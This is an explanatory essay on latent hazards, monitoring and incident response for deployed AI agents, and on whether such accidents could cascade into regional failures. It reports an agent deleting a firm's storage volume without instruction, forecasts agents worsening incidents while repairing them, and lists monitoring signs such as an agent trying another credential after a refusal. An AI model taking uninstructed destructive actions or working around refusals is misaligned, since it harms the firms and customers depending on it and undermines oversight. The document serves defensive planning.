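A hypothetical dairy cleans its pipes with a hot caustic solution. The pump normally runs at 1,000 revolutions a minute and produces 4 bar of pressure, but the control system permits any speed up to 1,500. The pipe is rated for 8 bar. If the pressure reaches 6 bar, the controller is supposed to open a downstream valve that returns the excess solution to the tank, but the valve rusted shut years ago and nobody knows.

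A manager asks an agent to shorten the cleaning, and it raises the speed to 1,500. In a pump of this kind, pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed, so without the return valve it becomes

$$4 \times \left(\frac{1{,}500}{1{,}000}\right)^2 = 9\ \text{bar}.$$

The controller signals the valve to open, and the screen displays "open" because it shows the command, not the valve's position. An old joint gives way and sprays hot caustic solution across the room. The agent stayed within its permitted range throughout. Whoever set that range looked at what the pump could do and assumed the valve worked.

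The dairy could have come across the problem at several earlier steps.

| Earlier step | What it would have turned up |
|---|---|
| Interviewing the staff | Possibly a technician who has never seen the valve move |
| HAZOP, with the guide word "more" | At higher pressure, the pipe depends on the return valve |
| FMEA | The valve can stick shut, and the screen wouldn't show it |
| STPA | Raising the speed is unsafe when the valve can't open |
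| Drawing the dependency graph | The link between pump, valve and pipe, but only from the piping plans, because it isn't in the network traffic |
| Comparing the agent's actions with past use | Nobody has run the pump above 1,200, so the valve has never had to open |
| A trial in a simulator | Nothing, if the simulator assumes a working valve |
| Testing the barrier | The valve doesn't move |

Only the test is certain to find the rust, but most of the other steps give the dairy a reason to run it. A technician can stop the pump, let the pipe cool and drain it, then signal the valve to open and watch whether it moves. The technician needs to watch the valve itself because a test that relied on the screen would pass despite the rust. The test takes perhaps half an hour.

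Until someone replaces the valve, the dairy should limit the pump to 1,200 revolutions per minute, which keeps the pressure just below 6 bar. It should set this limit in the motor's own controls, where the agent can't change it. After the valve is replaced, the dairy should add a sensor that reports the valve's actual position, and a pressure switch with its own wiring that cuts the motor at 7 bar.

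The agent should also raise the speed in small steps and check the pressure after each one. At 1,300 revolutions, a working valve would hold the pressure near 6 bar, but a stuck valve would let it reach about 6.8. An ordinary program could compare the measured pressure with the expected value and stop the speed increase while the pressure was still within the pipe's rating.

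## Watching the agent in use and responding when something breaks

The dairy's return valve worked when it was new, and an analysis that year would have correctly listed it as a sound barrier, but it later rusted. A team's hazard map, made up of its inventory of reach, list of hazards and dependency graph, likewise describes the system as it was when the team finished the map.

### Keeping the hazard map current

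Suppose a firm makes 20 changes a month to its programs, permissions and settings, and each has a 2% chance of making some entry in the map wrong. The chance that the map is still right after $m$ months is

$$0.98^{20m},$$

which is 67% after one month and 9% after six. With these invented figures, a yearly review would nearly always start from a map that had been wrong for months. It is better to reopen the map whenever certain events happen, and to recheck only the parts that the event affects.

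| Event | What to recheck | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or credential | Everything it can reach, and what it makes possible together with the old tools | The agent gets access to a supplier's portal, so it can now send order lists outside the firm |
| A changed dependency | Everything downstream, and the restore procedure | The web shop moves to another host, and the backups no longer include the current part numbers |
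| A new model version | The trial with planted hazards | The new model finishes jobs that the old one gave up on |
| A near miss | The hazard concerned, and others of the same type | At five in the afternoon a clerk finds the dummy order gone and puts it back |

A script can catch many events of the first two kinds by comparing each night's permission report and network connections with those of the night before. Near misses are harder to catch because someone has to report them. The clerk who puts the dummy order back prevents the loss but removes the only sign that anything happened. Reporting a near miss should take a minute and lead to no blame. A review every few months is still useful for finding changes, such as rust, that happen without any of these events.

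### What to watch

The PocketOS agent deleted the storage volume in nine seconds, so an alarm would have reached Crane only after the volume was gone. If a command can't be undone, software has to hold it before it runs. For problems that develop more slowly, an alert may be enough.

| What to watch | What a warning looks like | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible commands | The agent tries to erase deleted orders permanently | The command waits for a person, perhaps until morning |
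| Unusual volumes of change | The agent changes 400 orders in an hour, when it usually changes ten | A legitimate bulk job stops until somebody has checked it |
| Repeated failed attempts | The same command fails three times, or the agent tries another credential after a refusal | A brief network fault ends a task that one more attempt would have finished |
| Credentials used outside their purpose | A token meant for web domains sends a command about storage | An engineer loses access in the middle of an urgent repair |
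| Health of downstream systems | The order file is empty at half past one, or the stock program loses more than 1% of its records | Somebody gets out of bed because the firm has dropped a range of parts |

The wholesaler's original accident would have produced only the last of these warnings, because the agent did nothing out of the ordinary.

False alarms will usually outnumber real ones. Suppose an agent performs 200,000 actions a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the others. It will raise 18 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. That is tolerable if a false alarm only pauses the agent while another program runs a check. If each one calls a person, there will be five or six calls a day, and people will soon stop answering. According to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026), Google's reliability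 teams aim to keep on-call work (being available to deal with alerts) to 25% of each engineer's time.

Anthropic has Claude help sort the alerts for its own software builds and releases. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude studies the alerts from a new service for the first few days and suggests better thresholds. After that, it checks each alert against written criteria and decides whether to page somebody or let it wait until morning. This should spare people many false alarms, but Claude may wrongly decide that a real problem can wait. If an alert concerns a loss the firm could not survive, the firm should send it straight to a person.

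### Responding in order

Robert Saul, who manages an AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, wrote in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans. The basic plan for an agent that has caused damage has five steps.

1. **Stop the agent.** Block its further commands and revoke its credentials, so that a restarted session can't resume the task. A command that is already running needs a separate decision.
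2. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the prompts, tool calls, outputs and the system's own records to another account before restarting or restoring anything, because a restore can overwrite logs on the same volume.
3. **Check for changes still in progress.** The agent may have started background jobs or queued deletions that will continue without it. A recovery period for deleted data may also be about to expire.
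4. **Restore.** Load the backup into a copy first and compare it with the damaged data, which may contain newer orders. Then let customers back gradually, since a sudden rush could cause a metastable failure.
5. **Write the postmortem.** Record what was wrong before the agent started as well as what the agent did, and look for the same type of hazard elsewhere. Give each repair an owner and a date, and correct the hazard map.

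People under pressure are likely to skip the third step. If the wholesaler stops its agent at five o'clock but leaves the old nightly job running, the job will still delete every record at two in the morning.

Without good logs, a firm may have to shut down more than the incident requires. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp an incident's scope could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". If the wholesaler can't tell which orders its agent deleted, it has to close the web shop until the clerks have checked every order. A speaker on Google's reliability podcast described complex agent systems as difficult to debug and trace, so a trial is the time to find out whether the logs are adequate.

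### Why stopping halfway can be worse than finishing

If an agent is deleting files by mistake, somebody should kill the command at once, before it deletes more. But a data migration, which moves data or converts it to another form, can be more dangerous half-finished than finished.

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to convert its stock counts from single pieces to boxes of ten. The agent starts dividing the count for each of 10,000 parts by ten. The unusual volume of change triggers an alert, and somebody kills the process after 6,000 parts.

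The migration was converting all the stock counts from pieces to boxes of ten, but it stopped after 6,000 of the 10,000 parts. Now a count of 50 may mean 50 pieces or 500. If the web shop reads the counts as pieces, it shows a tenth of the real stock for the 6,000 converted parts and turns customers away. If it reads them as boxes, it shows ten times the real stock for the other 4,000 and sells parts the firm doesn't have. An agent told in a new session to "run the migration" might start it again from the beginning, which would divide the first 6,000 counts by ten a second time.

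The engineer should first close the shop and pause every job that reads or changes the counts. If the log shows which part the agent converted last, and the conversion was correct, finishing the other 4,000 is the quickest remedy. If the conversion was wrong or the log has gaps, restoring the earlier copy and re-entering any sales since the copy was made is safer.

Better preparation avoids the dilemma. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a migration is too large for that, the agent can write the new counts into a second column while the shop keeps using the first. Anyone can stop the agent without harm until somebody has checked the result and the shop switches over. If a job can't work this way, the plan should list the safe stopping points, because the person who gets the alert may never have seen the job.

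### Agents as first responders

An alert normally pages a person, who searches the logs, compares what they find and makes a guess. Boris Tane argues in *On-Call is Now Theatre* that this can take hours per incident and limits how fast a firm can build software. He would have agents respond first, and has started a company based on that idea. The agents would investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

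Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents would fix many incidents this way, which requires permission to change the system without asking. He forecasts that they will eventually face an incident too complex for them and make it worse while trying to fix it, before any person joins. People will then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done about it, perhaps while the agents are still issuing commands. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because he thinks their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more like a human colleague's.

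Results from 2026 give both of them some support. On the 90 problems in SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of faults, depending on the model and the software around it, and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 operations tasks written by people and released in October, also found significant room for improvement. These are test systems, and newer models may do better, but an agent that repairs even half of a firm's incidents could spare its staff a lot of night work.

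The failures bear more directly on Hochstein's forecast. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances to their tests, diagnosis became less accurate for every combination of model and software. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was investigating one of the disturbances. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising when it can't handle a problem, and an agent confidently investigating the wrong fault won't page anyone. The disturbances affected repairs less than diagnoses, which is good for customers, but an agent that gets a service running without finding the cause may leave the latent hazard in place.

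A limit on repair attempts, enforced by separate software, would reduce the danger. If each attempt has a 10% chance of making things worse, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. It also helps if the agent can undo a failed repair before trying the next one. An agent called Stratus, which works this way, had the highest repair rate in SREGym when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Clark and colleagues credit that mechanism. Hochstein's worry about people fighting the agents has a simple remedy too, if somebody prepares it. The first person to join needs one command that blocks every agent from making changes but lets them go on reading.

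#### Operators who lose their skill

Alerting someone quickly does little good if that person can no longer do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operators then lose the skills they need for those tasks, because physical and mental skills deteriorate without use.

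Bainbridge also pointed out that people can keep their full attention for only about half an hour on a process in which little happens. Someone who suddenly takes over a plant must first work out its current state, which an operator controlling it by hand would already know. The automation can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault, hiding the trend until it is beyond control. An agent that restarts a leaking program every night could hide the leak in the same way.

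Suppose four engineers take turns responding to a firm's 40 incidents a year, so each handles ten. If an agent repairs 78.5% of the incidents, the best rate in SREGym, each engineer handles only about two a year, all of which the agent failed to repair. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible.

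Software firms can give engineers practice with both real alerts and simulated incidents. An engineer could handle every fifth alert without the agent's help. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes a role-playing exercise that Google calls the Wheel of Misfortune, in which a team may re-create one of its own past incidents. Exercises like this can't cover a fault nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies as well as responses to particular faults. A team could also rehearse taking over after an agent has failed at three repairs, using only the agent's log to work out what it changed.

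### The official guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things they were not told to do. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

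The first two practices concern preparation, and one of them covers technical controls. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access a task needs, sending necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also want a written, software-enforced policy for responding to defined scenarios. Most relevant to latent hazards, they tell organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also favour infrastructure that is used once and then discarded, which keeps an agent from leaving things behind, but the logs have to be moved elsewhere first or they will be lost too.

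The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff. This includes scoring the severity of incidents and near misses, running drills for recovery and reporting as well as detection, and giving outsiders a way to report that an agent has affected them. Such a channel is useful only if somebody reads it. Railway's forum had a warning about immediate deletion eleven days before PocketOS lost its volume.

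The agencies recommend only one practice for recovery, which is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. At the wholesaler, someone would repeat the dangerous command in a copy of the system to confirm that the new barrier stops it. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies want executives to hear the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. This seems wise, since the people waiting for the agent's work are badly placed to judge whether it is safe to continue.

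The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Affected parties usually have the most urgent need. Crane's customers had people standing at the counter, and even a message saying that recovery was uncertain would have helped them plan. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) similarly argues that good communication during an outage reduces its effects on operations and supports the response.

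The agencies' definitions leave out some of the incidents that matter most for latent hazards. An "SI control incident" requires significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The PocketOS deletion fits, because nobody told the agent to delete a volume. The wholesaler's accident probably doesn't, because the office manager asked the agent to clear the failed orders and it did. The agencies define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, so the clerk's discovery of the missing dummy order might not count either. A firm that adopts these definitions should add a category for harm that results when an agent correctly carries out an instruction.

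Responsibilities are also unsettled when several companies are involved, as PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic were. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. Until those are clearer, a firm can ask each supplier before release whom to call at the weekend, which logs the supplier keeps and for how long, and whether it can recover deleted data.

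## Judging whether local accidents could become a catastrophe

PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend. Some people worry that similar accidents could one day stop electricity, payments or food deliveries across a whole region, without an attacker or an agent that meant harm. Such an interruption would be a catastrophe if it outlasted the stocks, spare equipment and outside help that people normally rely on until service returns.

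The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Essential services share components, such as cloud hosts, security software and AI models.
2. Those components contain hazards that nobody has discovered.
3. Many agents built on a few models may set off the same hazard at the same moment.
4. Recovery depends on some of the systems that have failed.

A supplier's faulty update can also be a trigger and, like an agent, can reach thousands of firms at once. The best evidence for the first two premises comes from one such update.

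### Shared components and the hazards in them

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a file of new detection rules. Machines that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them.

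CrowdStrike's root cause analysis describes a hazard that had been dormant since February. One part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. Until July, every set of rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read that position. The new rules checked it, and the program tried to read memory past the end of the list.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so machines that were switched off or offline during that time did not crash. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, and the crash could not spread from one machine to another. Repairs were slow because people had to fix many machines by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

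AI models are becoming shared components too. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in an AI supply chain typically sees and controls only its own part. If so, nobody can draw the full dependency graph. The paper is conceptual, and in its main example a hypothetical workplace chatbot turns an employee's remark about feeling overwhelmed into a formal mental health case. The example illustrates how parts can combine badly, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

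Sharing also has advantages, because a shared component has many users to find its faults and one supplier who can correct them for everybody. The wholesaler's nightly job had no other users, and its fault stayed in place for years. Sharing components therefore probably makes accidents rarer but the worst ones larger.

### Common-cause failure in numbers

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 0.1% chance of a serious incident on any day. On average, one firm a day has an incident. If the incidents are independent, ten or more firms would have one on the same day about once in 25,000 years, and the chance that all 1,000 have one on a given day is $0.001^{1000}$, or $10^{-3000}$.

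Now suppose that 1% of each firm's risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as an update from the same supplier. The daily chance of that cause is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

so all 1,000 firms fail together about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years. Safety engineers call the shared proportion the beta factor.

| Share of each firm's risk that is common to all | All 1,000 firms fail together |
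|---|---|
| None | Practically never |
| 0.1% | About once in 2,700 years |
| 1% | About once in 270 years |
| 10% | About once in 27 years |

A firm can't tell from its own incidents which row it is in, because in every row it has about one incident every 1,000 days. The combined history of all the firms doesn't help much more, because even with a 10% share, a decade would pass without a mass failure about 69% of the time.

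Using different suppliers reduces the number of firms that are likely to fail at once. If the firms divide evenly among five suppliers whose faults are independent, a shared failure happens five times as often, about every 55 years, but it stops only 200 firms. The average number of firm failures is the same, but during each shared failure the other 800 firms are still working and can serve some of the stopped firms' customers.

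Nobody knows the real share, and the outages of November 2026 don't help estimate it, because nobody has shown they had a common cause.

### Would many agents act alike?

Programs written by different companies can act alike, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to MarketWatch's summary of the report by the two American market regulators, American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

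A fund manager used a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Many other firms' systems paused in response to the strange prices. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers. Buy orders for one large index fund fell to a quarter of their morning level.

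At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices stabilised. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose, so its selling alone was not enough to cause a crash. A pause works well for shares because people can hold them until trading resumes. An electricity grid can't stop for five seconds, because power stations have to produce electricity at the moment people use it.

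The evidence is mixed on how similar AI models are. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so 60% is well above chance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite this result as a reason not to rely on agreement between several agents. But the result comes from test questions, and the rate may be different for tasks such as repairing a server.

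The robot tasks in *SayDo* showed that models differ more when they act. Qu and colleagues found that even the same model behaved very differently across products.

Even when agents respond differently to the same fault, many firms can be damaged at once. Suppose a bad update presents the same fault to agents at 1,000 firms on one morning, and each agent has a 20% chance of choosing a destructive repair. About 200 firms will suffer damage at around the same time, even though no agent influenced another, because the fault reached them all at once.

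Researchers could measure how much different models add to or reduce this danger. If models A and B do harm in shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of a set of test situations, and their failures are unrelated, both will do harm in a share

$$p_A \times p_B$$

of them. With 20% each, that is 4%. If they fail in exactly the same situations, it is 20%. The replications by Wang and colleagues would be a good place to start, since five models faced the same hazards, but the average rates don't show whether the models failed in the same cases.

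#### Agents that work across organisations

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. For each, they list likely failures and who could prevent them. Their analysis draws on other people's experiments and on conversations with companies rather than on measurements of their own.

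Those conversations are fairly reassuring about the present. Companies rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, though agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. But Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can become part of a system that spans organisations without planning to, for example when a customer starts using an agent to deal with the firm's agent. They also warn that many copies of one agent can repeat the same flaw, which employees who think independently would not do.

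It would help if agents caught one another's mistakes, but one cited experiment gives little evidence that they do. In a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task, a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

### The 2003 blackout and recovery

Devices that protect one part of a system can spread a failure to the rest. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes an early case from November 1965. Five lines carried power from a plant in Ontario towards Toronto. A relay, which disconnects a line when it detects trouble, opened one of them because its load exceeded a setting that the operating staff did not know about. If five lines share a load equally and one disconnects, each of the others has to carry

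$$\frac{5}{4} = 1.25$$

times as much as before. The other four disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the blackout that followed affected 30 million people.

In August 2003, a larger cascade affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Trouble had built up for more than an hour in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. After a key line disconnected at 16:05:57, the cascade took about seven minutes. According to an engineering course text by Layton, relays on many important lines reacted to overloads as well as to faults.

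The blackout stopped where supply and demand happened to balance. In one surviving area, mostly in western New York, hydroelectric plants kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts of demand, and engineers restored New York and Ontario from there. Québec was almost unaffected because its links to neighbouring grids use direct current, which transmits disturbances less readily. But such links can't provide instant help when a generator fails.

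Operators can stop a cascade if they act before it speeds up. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator said the 2003 failure would have stayed local if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and started a blackout in the American West that affected 2 million people. Similar conditions arose the next day, but when the voltage began to collapse around Boise, an operator contained the disturbance by disconnecting some customers by hand.

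The grid also shows how recovery may depend on what has failed. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so an area that still has power is extremely valuable for restarting the rest. Computer systems have similar dependencies. After the CrowdStrike update, some firms needed recovery keys to unlock encrypted disks but had stored the keys on servers that had crashed. During its October 2025 outage, AWS had to repair some of its own tools before it could finish the recovery. These dependencies delayed recovery by hours or days but did not prevent it in any of these cases.

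### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however careful the operators are. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly and there is little slack. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed.

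Perrow thought that complexity requires operators who are free to investigate strange events, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation can fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help because they create further interactions, as the relay in Ontario did. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

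Agents could increase both properties, because they create new connections with the credentials they find and act faster than staff.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley responded to this pessimism by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew lands aircraft in quick succession on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of its members are young and soon replaced. The researchers found that the crew followed strict rank in routine work, but in an emergency the people with the most relevant knowledge took over. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. The crew also practised constantly and treated small errors as warnings. Carriers thus combined central control with local freedom, which Perrow had considered nearly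 impossible.

Two later works show that the dispute is hard to settle. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, but he found so many near misses that he judged Perrow's theory the stronger. Hopkins disputes Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had also misread the situation, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, better sharing of information could have prevented an accident that Perrow thought inevitable. Railway's forum thread was a similar missed warning.

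The Berkeley findings are encouraging for a single firm that trains its staff and can afford spare capacity. They apply less well to a chain of hosts, model developers and customers, because nobody commands the whole chain or trains its members together. Electricity companies were in a similar position in 2003, when they followed reliability rules voluntarily. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress provided for this in 2005. No comparable system exists for firms that share an AI model.

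### Separation, manual operation and the record so far

Separating a plant's office network from its machinery should keep an accident in the office from reaching the equipment, but many plants don't separate them fully. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by Forescout, a company that sells network security. To control equipment in the other 87%, an agent would still need a route and usually a credential. Isolating those segments may be difficult. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told The IT Nerd that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems.

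If the control system fails, staff may be able to run the plant by hand. In a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, only 15% said their organisations could fully do so for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said partially and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*), so at most 11% can have said their organisations were not capable at all. The question was about continuing safe production, and unlike a furniture factory, a waterworks that can't produce by hand can't simply close for a week.

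Executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if their office computer systems were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that the two surveys asked different questions, that SANS didn't state how many executives replied, and that seven security vendors sponsored the research. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. Having such a plan is easier than running a plant by hand for two days, so the earlier figure does not prove a decline.

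Manual fallback is a real barrier in some plants, but many others have not tested it, and it may also depend on very few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 29% test their recovery plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them.

None of the agent accidents described in the earlier sections cut off power, water or payments for a region. Most affected one firm, and PocketOS had its data back within days. This record is the strongest argument against expecting a catastrophe, but agents still control little essential equipment, so they have had few chances to cause such an interruption. Past accidents are also a poor guide to the size of the next one. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that very large blackouts occur more often than a normal distribution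 would predict. If accidents ten times as large are only ten times as rare, a hundred small accidents a year imply one a year that is a hundred times as large.

It therefore seems plausible that agents could trigger an accident on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. A catastrophe is much harder to justify on this evidence, because the failure would have to last for weeks, affect essential services, and leave no working area nearby to help. In all three precedents, something outside the failure survived it or stopped it: hydroelectric plants in New York, an exchange's automatic pause, and the 99% of Windows machines that did not crash.

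The risk would grow if firms also gave repairs to agents that depend on the same components. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by the Australian company Telstra in which agents detect network outages and move critical programs to healthy hardware. Such agents could shorten many outages, but if they run on the same host or model as the service they repair, one fault could disable both. A firm should therefore check that its staff can still restore the service when that host and model are unavailable.
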